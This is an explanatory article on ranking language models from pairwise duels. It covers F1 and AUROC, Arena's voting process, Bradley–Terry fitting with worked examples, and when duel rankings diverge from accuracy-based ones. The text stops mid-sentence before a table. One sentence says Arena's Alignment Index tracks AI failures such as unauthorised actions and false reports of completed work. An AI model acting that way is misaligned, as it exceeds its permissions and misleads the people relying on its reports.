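# Ranking language models by pairwise duels: methods, statistics and limits

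## What is a duel between language models, and what does it replace?

A duel compares two language models on the same input. Each model writes an answer, and a judge picks the better one or calls a tie. The judge may be a member of the public, a paid expert, another language model or a mechanical rule. A statistical method then turns thousands or millions of verdicts into one ranked list. The best-known list comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, where anonymous visitors do the judging.

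The older practice is to score each model by itself. An evaluator runs the model on a set of questions with known answers and computes a number, called an absolute metric. This is still the usual way to test a system whose output can be marked right or wrong.

### Scores for one model at a time

Take a program that flags toxic comments, and suppose that people have already labelled 100 comments, 20 of them toxic and 80 harmless. Those labels are the reference answers. Setting the program's output against them gives four counts, which make up a confusion matrix:

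| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (20) | 15 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
| Harmless (80) | 10 false positives (FP) | 70 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of comments that the program got right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN} = \frac{85}{100} = 0.85$$

That looks respectable until one notices that a program which never flags anything would reach 0.80 on the same comments, simply because most comments are harmless. Precision and recall ignore the true negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the program caught:

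$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.60 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{30}{45} \approx 0.67$$

A harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers it averages. A program that flagged all 100 comments would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 would be only 0.33. The program that never flags anything has an F1 of zero.

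All of these need reference labels and a yes-or-no output. AUROC needs the labels too, but it also needs graded scores to be of much use: the program has to attach a number to each comment, say a 0.83 probability of toxicity, where a bare flag would do for F1. An evaluator can then slide the cut-off for flagging from strict to lenient and plot recall against the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged. That plot is the receiver operating characteristic, and AUROC is the area under it. The same number has a second reading, as the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with equal scores counting half:

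$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \left[ \mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j) \right]$$

Here *i* runs over the toxic comments, *j* over the harmless ones, and *s* is the program's score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the program gives only flags, 1,050 pairs are in the right order, 50 are in the wrong order and 500 are tied, so the AUROC is about 0.81. Graded scores would break most of those 500 ties, which could raise or lower the AUROC.

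So AUROC is already a tally of pairwise comparisons, with half credit for ties. But it compares one model's scores on two examples, whereas a duel compares two models on the same example.

### Keeping count of duels

*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) defines both approaches. An absolute metric, which the paper calls a "global score", is a function that takes one model's outputs and the reference answers and returns a number. A duel is a function that takes two models' outputs on one example, together with the reference answer, and returns the winner or a tie. With *m* models, every example yields *m*(*m* − 1)/2 duels. The paper's toxic-comment dataset has 63,812 comments, so comparing nine models on it takes 36 duels per comment, or about 2.3 million in all. The judge was a rule that picked the output closer to the correct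 answer. A human judge can do without the reference answer, which makes duels attractive for chatbots.

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, code a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, which is the usual convention. Adding up those points for every pair gives a table of wins. Suppose three models, A, B and C, fight ten duels per pair:

| | Points against A | Points against B | Points against C | Win rate |
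|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 8 | 15/20 = 75% |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 9/20 = 45% |
| C | 2 | 4 | – | 6/20 = 30% |

The 7 in the first row could stand for six wins and two ties. Sorting models by the win rate in the last column is the simplest way to rank them from duels, and it is reasonable when the schedule is balanced.

Win rate is much less reliable when the schedule is unbalanced. If B meets the weak model C ninety times instead of ten and wins at the same pace, B's overall win rate climbs from 45% to 57%, although B has not changed. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, made this complaint about rankings of translation systems, where a system could rise by the luck of drawing poor opponents. Most leaderboards therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a hidden strength for each competitor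 and accounts for the opponents it faced.

To compare a ranking from duels with a ranking from, say, F1, researchers use a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Spearman's rho works from the gap *d* between a model's two places, and Kendall's tau from the number of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order (*C*) or in opposite orders (*D*). For *n* models without tied places:

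$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, rho is 0.8 and tau is 0.67. A single swap between neighbours lowers both coefficients this much because the list is short, and many published comparisons cover fewer than ten models.

### From reference answers to votes

Ranking by human comparison is older than chatbots. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the annual machine translation contest WMT had people rate translations for fluency and adequacy on five-point scales in 2006, and switched to ranking in 2007. In the procedure Sakaguchi and colleagues describe, a judge saw a source sentence, a reference translation and the output of five systems, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave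 ten pairwise comparisons. The organisers treated the human ranking as the primary result and measured automatic metrics against it. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016) reports that WMT collected 542,000 judgments that year.

Translation research has since largely moved from side-by-side comparison to absolute judgments. In 2016 the contest also tried direct assessment, in which annotators give each translation a score between 0 and 100. As systems improved, annotators using that method began to score good human translations below machine output, and from 2021 the organisers brought in schemes in which annotators mark individual errors and grade their severity. Kocmi (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators did the marking in 2025. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced a "contrastive" version of error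 marking, so side-by-side comparison may be returning. Absolute judgments of this kind are harder to collect on a public website than in a contest with trained staff and a written protocol.

Elsewhere in language research, benchmarks with fixed answers were the norm. GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, and its successor SuperGLUE compare a model's output with established correct answers. Daynauth and colleagues point out that this method fails for creative writing or open conversation, where a correct answer is hard to define or does not exist. Many different wedding toasts could be good, for example, and similarity to one stored toast would be a poor measure of their quality.

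*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper of the Arena platform, raised two further objections. Closed questions miss the back-and-forth of real use, and a fixed test set can leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memorized answers. To address these problems, the platform lets users ask their own questions and judge the answers.

Chiang and colleagues decided against asking users to mark each answer out of ten, because it is difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard and easier for them to choose the better of two answers. Later evidence supports this decision, at least in part, because Arena's voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023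 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Arena also let voters reject both answers, which is an absolute judgment. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. Harder prompts and changes to the website did not account for the trend. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend (0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

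That stability is well established only for 2024. In the first months of the data, when there were few votes and only a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell. Duels also lack an absolute scale, so a model can win every duel and still be wrong every time if its opponents are worse.

### One Arena vote, from prompt to leaderboard

Chatbot Arena began as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. It collected its first votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from 90,000 users by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes a little more than a year later. The researchers formed a company in 2025. The site took its present name in 2026 as it expanded beyond language models, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*.

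A visitor starts a vote by typing their own prompt. The platform then draws two models. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), usually gives each publicly available model the same chance of selection, with extra weight for new models and those near the top of the ranking. At least one of the two must be publicly available; the other may be an unreleased model under a codename.

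The two answers appear side by side without the models' names. In the design that Chiang and colleagues describe, the visitor can continue the conversation until a winner emerges, or choose "tie" or "both are bad" if none does. Of the roughly 1.8 million blind votes in the log that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% rejected both answers, so more than a third went to neither model.

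The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, and it draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. According to its *FAQ*, Arena doesn't count votes that visitors cast after seeing the names, or votes from the side-by-side mode, in which visitors choose the two models themselves. The original team also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

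Since May 2026, votes have also come from ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turned 10% of these chats into duels between two randomly drawn models, and those votes now count. These duels begin when a conversation is already under way, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. The platform drops a duel if the user skips the vote, so every duel that counts has a winner.

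Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, reweighting them so that a language model's score does not depend on how often the platform showed each pairing. A language model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the public list. It must also be generally available as downloadable weights, through an API or in a public service, unless it is due for release within two weeks.

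On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, so a 7-point lead means an expected 51 wins in 100 duels. The model in fifteenth place, with 1,493 points, would be expected to win about 45 of 100 duels against the leader.

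The platform is far larger than that one list. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors around the end of June 2026. The platform has separate leaderboards for web search, for questions about images and documents, for building web pages, and for making and editing pictures and video. Visitors can also filter the text ranking by occupation. The ranking for software and IT services had about 3.1 million votes on the same November day, and its top two models were one point apart.

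Some newer lists do not rely on preference votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on long tasks with tools, using signals from the session such as whether the user downloaded the resulting file, expressed disapproval or had to try again. The Alignment Index followed in October and tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work.

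## How does the Bradley–Terry model turn duels into a ranking?

The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor one positive number, its strength, and assumes that nothing except the two strengths affects the odds of a duel. If *i* has strength $p_i$ and *j* has strength $p_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a competitor's chance of winning a duel is its strength divided by the sum of both competitors' strengths, so a language model of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three duels out of four. Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so a statistician estimates the strengths that best explain the verdicts and ranks the competitors by them. Because the formula includes the opponent's strength, a competitor can't climb merely by facing weak opponents, as it could with raw win rates.

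The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields that took up the method. Chatbot Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, when it had about 130,000 votes on more than 40 language models. It had previously used online Elo, which adjusts two ratings after each duel. Chiang and colleagues reported that the Bradley–Terry ratings were significantly more stable.

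### Odds and the logistic curve

The same model has a second form, which uses the logarithm of each strength, $s_i = \ln p_i$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their log-strengths, and it follows a logistic curve. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%, so each further step adds less.

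In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that *i* beats *j* are $p_i / p_j$, so odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are two to one that A beats B and two to one that B beats C, they must be four to one that A beats C. This rule lets a leaderboard compare two language models that have never been paired in a duel. It is also an empirical claim that votes can contradict.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of the formula. One, from 1955, derives it from the multiplication rule alone. Another considers all the sets of win probabilities that would reproduce each competitor's total wins and uses the one with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the one that assumes least beyond those totals. A third treats each competitor's performance in a duel as its strength plus random noise. Noise with a particular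 skewed distribution, the Gumbel, gives the Bradley–Terry model, while bell-shaped noise gives the older Thurstone–Mosteller model. The two models usually produce very similar fits, so the exact shape of the curve rarely decides a ranking.

### What the fit has to match

Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times *i* beat *j*, and $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ for the number of duels between them. For any proposed set of strengths, the probability of the observed results is, up to a constant, the likelihood:

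$$L = \prod_{i \neq j} \left( \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} \right)^{w_{ij}}$$

The usual estimate is the set of strengths that makes *L* as large as possible. To find it, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to $p_i$, set the result to zero and multiply through by $p_i$. What remains is one equation for each competitor:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij} \, \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The left side is the number of duels that *i* won, and the right side is its expected number of wins against the opponents it faced. At the best-fitting strengths, the two are equal for every competitor.

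The equation implies that, once the schedule is fixed, the fitted strengths depend only on each competitor's total wins. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. Reversing all three results still leaves each with one win, so the fitted strengths don't change. For a fixed list of opponents, beating the strongest counts no more than beating the weakest. The strength of the opponents matters because it affects how many wins a competitor of a given strength should expect from the schedule.

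### A worked example

Suppose four language models, A, B, C and D, have fought 630 duels. A beat B 200–100, B beat C 20–10, and C beat D 240–60. No other pair has met.

C has the highest raw win rate, with 250 wins in 330 duels, or 76%. A has 200 wins in 300, or 67%. But nearly all of C's wins came against D, which looks weak, while all of A's came against B, which has a winning record against C.

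The balance equations settle the matter one competitor at a time. A has met only B, so its equation has just two unknowns:

$$300 \cdot \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = 200 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_A = 2\,p_B$$

B won 120 duels in all. With $p_A = 2p_B$, its expected wins against A come to 100, so the other 20 must come from its 30 duels with C:

$$30 \cdot \frac{p_B}{p_B + p_C} = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_B = 2\,p_C$$

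C won 250. Its expected wins against B are now 10, which leaves 240 to come from its 300 duels with D:

$$300 \cdot \frac{p_C}{p_C + p_D} = 240 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_C = 4\,p_D$$

D's equation is redundant because D's expected wins are already 60. Setting C's strength to 1 gives A, B, C and D strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 0.25, which ranks them in that order.

| | Wins | Duels | Raw win rate | Fitted strength | Average chance against the other three |
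|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 300 | 67% | 4 | 80% |
| B | 120 | 330 | 36% | 2 | 63% |
| C | 250 | 330 | 76% | 1 | 44% |
| D | 60 | 300 | 20% | 0.25 | 12% |

The last column gives each competitor's expected win rate on a balanced schedule. A's rate is the average of 67% against B, 80% against C and 94% against D, although A has never met C or D. C falls from 76% to 44%, and B rises from 36% to 63%.

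The correction depends on very little evidence, because the model can compare A with C only by using the 30 duels between B and C. If C had won those duels 20–10, which would have changed only ten of the 630 results, A and C would have come out exactly level. The strengths alone don't show this sensitivity, which is one reason leaderboards publish confidence intervals beside them.

### Finding the strengths by repeated correction

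The example is easy because the duels form a chain, so each equation brings in only one new unknown. On a real leaderboard every competitor has met many others, the equations are tangled together, and no general formula solves them. Zermelo's method is to guess the strengths, work out what the equations imply, and repeat with the improved guess. Dividing both sides of the balance equation by the sum on the right, without its factor $p_i$, gives his update:

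$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij} / (p_i + p_j)}$$

All four competitors in the example start with a strength of 1. Every sum $p_i + p_j$ is then 2, so the first pass sets each strength to twice the raw win rate, and C leads. Later passes correct for the strength of opponents, and A's opponent turns out to be better than C's usual one. A overtakes C on the fourth pass, but the strengths converge slowly after that.

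Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations into a different update:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, p_j / (p_i + p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji} / (p_i + p_j)}$$

The top line counts *i*'s wins and gives more weight to those against strong opponents. The bottom line counts its losses and gives more weight to those against weak ones. Both methods end at the same strengths, because both are solving the same equations. Here is how they progress on the four-model example, rescaled so that C stays at 1:

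| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zermelo, after 1 pass | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Zermelo, after 4 passes | 1.06 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Zermelo, after 10 passes | 1.45 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Newman, after 10 passes | 3.17 | 1.62 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Final strengths | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

After ten passes Zermelo's method still has B below C, and anyone who stopped there would publish the wrong order.

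In Newman's own, much larger tests on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method needed 1,270 passes on average and Newman's needed 12. Each method had to bring every player's chance of beating an average player within one millionth of its final value. The gain was smaller on real data without ties, ranging from about 3 times for plays in American football to 41 times for photographs that people had compared by apparent age.

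Newman's method is fast partly because it updates the strengths one at a time, so each update can use the results of the previous ones. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) proves that if all strengths are updated at once, the method may never converge when the competitors form two groups and duels take place only between the groups. The chain above is such a case, with A and C in one group and B and D in the other. Zermelo's method converges with either kind of update.

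Many leaderboards use ordinary logistic regression instead of either method, since the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up for a platform where researchers judge answers to scientific questions. Each duel becomes one row of data, with +1 in the column of the language model shown first, −1 in the column of the one shown second, and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the first one won. Standard software then finds a coefficient for each column, which is that language model's log-strength. All duels enter the calculation together, so their order makes no difference. Arena does much the same with Arena-Rank, an open-source package it released when it was called LMArena. At its release, the package computed every leaderboard on the site.

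### Fixing the scale, and when no finite answer exists

Doubling every strength leaves the win probabilities unchanged, because the factor of two cancels in $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. The duels therefore determine only the ratios of strengths, and the scale must be set by convention. The example set C's strength to 1. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so a strength of 3 means three-to-one odds of beating an average player. Both conventions give the same ranking and predictions, but strengths from different leaderboards can't be compared unless the leaderboards share a convention and some competitors.

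Some sets of duels don't determine every language model's strength, whatever convention is used. If a model has won all its duels, raising its estimated strength always makes that record more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. For the same reason, the best estimate for a model that has lost every duel is zero. And if the models form two groups that have never met, the duels contain no information about how the groups compare, because doubling all the strengths in one group would fit the data equally well.

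A less obvious failure occurs in the four-model chain if B wins all 30 of its duels with C. Every model still has at least one win and one loss, and the duels connect all four. But neither model in the lower pair has beaten either model in the upper pair, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the pairs widens. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restates a 1957 theorem that gives the general condition. A unique finite answer exists if and only if, however one splits the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

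Long-established language models on a busy site will nearly always meet the condition. New models with few duels may not, nor may systems in small studies where one is far ahead. The standard remedy is to add a little invented data. Newman gives each player two fictitious games against an average player, one won and one lost, which guarantees finite strengths. A language model that had won all ten of its duels against average opponents would then have eleven wins and one loss, and a strength of 11. With a hundred straight wins, it would have a strength of 101. These numbers are usable, but they depend heavily on the invented loss, and a different correction would produce different ones.

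### When every pair meets equally often

The correction for opponents has work to do only when opponents differ. Suppose that every pair meets exactly *n* times, and let $W_i$ be the total wins of *i*. Now imagine that each competitor also fights *n* duels against itself and wins half of them. Adding those to both sides of the balance equation gives

$$W_i + \frac{n}{2} = n \sum_{\text{all } j} \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

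where the sum now includes *i* itself. The right side is the same function for everybody, with only $p_i$ changing from one competitor to the next, and it goes up whenever $p_i$ goes up. So whoever has more wins has the higher strength, and the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins.

The earlier table of three models, with ten duels per pair, gives an example. A had 15 points, B had 9 and C had 6. The fitted strengths are about 3.8, 1.6 and 1, in the same order. The fit has to match A's total of 15 points, but not the record of each pair. The fitted strengths predict that A takes 7.1 points from B and 7.9 from C, while A actually took 7 and 8.

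If nine systems all process the same test set and a rule compares every pair on every example, an evaluator can get the Bradley–Terry order by counting wins. Fitting the model is still useful for estimating each system's strength and, from the strengths, predicting the result for each pair. Counting wins isn't enough for Arena, because some pairs of models meet more often than others.

### What a gap in points means

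Leaderboards rarely print strengths as ratios. They convert them to the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

$$R_i = 400 \log_{10} p_i + \text{constant} \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

The constant shifts every rating by the same amount. If C in the worked example gets 1,000 points, then A has 1,241, B has 1,120 and D has 759. Each doubling of strength adds about 120 points, and each unit of log-strength adds about 174. Ratings can be reported on this scale without using the Elo update rule, which is a separate way to calculate them.

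| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 24 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.4% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 66.6% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

When the lead is small, each rating point adds roughly 0.14 percentage points to the leading model's chance of winning. A 7-point gap, like the one at the top of Arena's text list, therefore adds about 1 percentage point, which is too small for a visitor to notice by trying both models on a handful of prompts.

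A ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, and sometimes the gaps are small across the entire list. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people who work in advertising and marketing to choose between anonymous answers to briefs for 100 brands. The 11,012 duels covered sixteen language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to systems new in 2025. DeepSeek Chat came first with a log-strength of 0.18, and the last-placed model had −0.27. That difference of 0.45 corresponds to about 78 Elo points, so the first model would beat the last only about 61% of the time. Neighbours in the ranking were on average about 5 points apart, which gives the higher-ranked model a less than 51% chance of winning.

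The ranks "first" and "sixteenth" make the difference sound much larger than it is. For an agency choosing among these systems, cost or speed could easily matter more than the ranking, and Bhat and colleagues give similar advice.

But a small gap does not prove that the answers were similarly good. Strengths measure how reliably judges prefer one competitor to another, and judges who disagree or don't pay attention bring all the strengths closer together. If half of all voters picked at random, a true lead of 400 points would look like one of about 150. The 61% may mean that the language models were equally good at advertising, or that advertising people have very different tastes, and the strengths alone are not enough to tell which.

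### What the model takes for granted

The 427 language models on Arena's text list form 90,951 possible pairs, each with its own true win probability. The Bradley–Terry model describes all of these probabilities with 426 free parameters, which makes it possible to rank the language models from limited data. The small number of parameters comes from the assumption that each language model has one strength, which is the same for every prompt, judge and opponent.

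Language models are better at some tasks than others. In the Creativity Benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when the brief asked for "wild ideas" but was comparatively weak on short consumer insights. Judges in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower with judges in Britain and Australia. Bhat and colleagues warn that the margins were small, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, when a model's strengths do vary, its single score is an average over the particular mix of prompts and judges. A site with more programmers among its visitors could therefore rank the same models differently without any error.

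Averaging over prompts can also distort predictions for pairs that were never compared directly. Suppose A, B and C are equally good on half of all prompts, which are easy, while on the other half A beats B at nine to one and B beats C at nine to one. Over all prompts, A then beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives A an 84% chance against C. The true figure is 74%, because A has no advantage over C on the easy prompts. The model gets the order right but overstates A's advantage over C. When preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of strengths can reproduce them.

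The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the separate duels, which is correct only if the duels are independent. But one person may vote many times, and fifty votes from one person who likes long answers contain less information than fifty votes from fifty different people. Treating these votes as independent makes the estimated strengths look more certain than they are. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual theory also assumes that opponents are chosen without regard to their strength. Arena deliberately violates this assumption by giving the leaders extra duels.

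Finally, Bradley–Terry assumes that a strength does not change over time. A vote from 2023 counts as much as one from last week if both concern the same entry on the list, which is partly why Bradley–Terry ratings are steadier than online Elo. The assumption suits a language model that its developer has frozen, but not a product that its maker keeps revising under one name. Chatbot Arena addressed this problem in the same update that introduced the Bradley–Terry model, by splitting GPT-4 into separate entries for its March and June 2023 versions. Statisticians have also built versions of the model in which strength varies over time, but these have more parameters to estimate from the same duels.

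## When do duels and metrics such as F1 and AUROC disagree?

When every answer is either right or wrong and every model answers every question, duels and accuracy always rank the models in the same order. Duels and a metric can disagree when the metric weighs errors unequally, as F1 does, or when answers are scored on a scale.

### Right-or-wrong questions

Suppose that *m* language models answer the same *N* questions, and a rule awards a duel to the model that was right when the other was wrong. If both were right or both were wrong, each gets half a point. Write *x* = 1 for a right answer and *x* = 0 for a wrong one. From a single duel with *j*, model *i* then gets

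$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_i - x_j)$$

points. Over all *N* questions, the duels that *i* won minus the duels it lost equal $C_i - C_j$, the difference between the two models' numbers of correct answers, because questions that both got right cancel out. Adding up the points against all opponents gives

$$W_i = \frac{(m-1)N}{2} + \frac{m\,C_i - C_{\text{total}}}{2}$$

where $C_{\text{total}}$ counts the correct answers of all models together. Only $C_i$ differs from one model to the next, so the model with more correct answers has more points. Every pair has met equally often, and on such a schedule Bradley–Terry ranks by total points. The duel ranking is therefore the accuracy ranking.

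The formula also implies that adding a model to the pool or removing one can't change the order of the others. A right answer is worth *m*/2 points more than a wrong one, whether the question is easy or hard.

Many evaluators drop ties instead of splitting the point, and with three or more models the guarantee then fails. Take 100 questions and three models:

| Who answered correctly | Questions |
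|---|---|
| All three | 50 |
| Only A | 11 |
| A and B | 10 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A and C | 1 |
| Nobody | 18 |

Models A, B and C answer 72, 70 and 61 of 100 questions correctly. Duels rank them in that order if ties count as half a point for each model. If ties are dropped, A beats B 12–10 and C 21–10, while B beats C 10–1. The fitted strengths are then about 3.1 for B, 2.7 for A and 1 for C, so B ranks first even though A is more accurate. This happens because B and C had the same result on 89 questions, and dropping those makes B's small advantage over C look much larger.

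Such reversals seem uncommon in practice. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) compared 72 ways of ranking 20 language models on four olympiad-style mathematics contests, with 30 questions per contest and 80 attempts at each question. They note that Bradley–Terry without ties need not approach the accuracy order even with unlimited data, but it matched that order exactly on the hardest contest. Between 19 and 34 of the other methods also matched the accuracy order exactly, depending on the contest. The number of attempts mattered more than the ranking method. With one attempt per question, even the best methods had a Kendall's tau of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the order from all 80 attempts.

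De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, give an example with more models. Their benchmark has 6,690 multiple-choice questions about what a technician should check when a fault-detection rule goes off in equipment such as a boiler or an air-handling unit. They fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to 633,252 duels between 29 language models, leaving out ties. The ratings had a correlation of 0.993 with accuracy, and the two rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.997. Since the ratings and accuracy are calculated from the same right and wrong answers, most of that agreement is mathematically inevitable, and it doesn't independently confirm either ranking.

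Some models rank differently by rating than by accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet, which answered 68.3% of questions correctly, is seventh by rating, one point ahead of an entry for OpenAI's o1 that answered 68.5% correctly. Dropping ties can cause such a swap, although a one-point lead is far too small to matter.

The larger moves come instead from a difference in weighting. The benchmark's headline figure, "macro" accuracy, gives each of 16 equipment types equal weight, whereas duels give each question equal weight, and 58% of the questions concern air-handling units. By macro accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet is only 14th, and DeepSeek-V3 is sixth despite being outside the top ten by rating. The 0.993 may not refer to macro accuracy, because the column labelled "macro" beside the ratings matches the plain share of correct answers on the benchmark's main question type.

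De Silva and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 405B, which they place 24th by rating and 18th by macro accuracy. They explain the gap by saying that the model answers many easy questions but loses to models that solve harder ones. However, their leaderboard places it 22nd by macro accuracy, which would reduce the gap from six places to two.

### When positives are rare

F1 can disagree with accuracy even on yes-or-no answers, and when it does, duels agree with accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic. Classifier A labels every comment harmless. Classifier B catches 40 of the toxic comments but also flags 60 harmless ones.

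| | Toxic comments caught (of 50) | Harmless comments passed (of 950) | Accuracy | F1 | Duels won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 950 | 0.95 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 890 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 40 |

The other 900 duels are ties, so A wins 60–40, although it catches no toxic comments and is useless as a filter. Duels count a missed toxic comment and a false alarm equally, so B's 60 false alarms outweigh its 40 catches. F1 ignores true negatives, which are all that A gets right, so A scores zero and B ranks higher.

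To make both classes matter equally, an evaluator can count each duel on a toxic comment 19 times, since there are 19 harmless comments for each toxic one. B then wins 760–60. This weighting gives the same order as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 0.50 for A and 0.87 for B. No fixed weights reproduce the F1 order in general, because F1 is a ratio of totals, so how much one more caught toxic comment raises it depends on how many false alarms the classifier has raised.

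One of the nine classifiers that Levtsov and Ustalov compared on toxic comments is close to A. This classifier, a Bayesian version of the language model XLM-RoBERTa, had an accuracy of 0.849, an F1 of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. DistilBERT, a smaller model, had a slightly lower accuracy of 0.835 but an F1 of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.88. The Bayesian model ranked above DistilBERT in duels between yes-or-no answers.

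### When outputs carry a confidence score

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the examples, so halving all of the model's scores or squeezing them towards the middle leaves it unchanged. If a duel is won by the model whose score is nearer the correct label, the same squeeze can reverse most of the verdicts, because the duel compares the two models' raw scores.

A classifier that gives every toxic comment 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 makes no mistakes, and its AUROC is 1. A second classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 and is right 90% of the time in each class has an AUROC of 0.9. Yet the second classifier wins 90% of the duels, because whenever it is right its score equals the label, while the first classifier's score is always 0.4 away.

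Levtsov and Ustalov found this effect in real data when they compared duels with absolute metrics on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Systems | Possible duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Flag toxic comments | 63,812 | 9 | 2,297,232 |
| SST-5 | Sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment | 2,210 | 8 | 61,880 |
| CEval | Rewrite a text so that its sentiment is reversed | 488 | 6 | 7,320 |

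They fitted Bradley–Terry to a random sample of these duels, with the usual half point for a tie. For each pair of systems, they drew 12*m* log *m* duels with replacement, where *m* is the number of systems. If the logarithm is natural, this is about 237 duels per pair on Jigsaw.

On Jigsaw they ran the duels twice, first on the raw confidence scores and then on scores rounded to 0 or 1. The Spearman correlations with the absolute metrics were very different:

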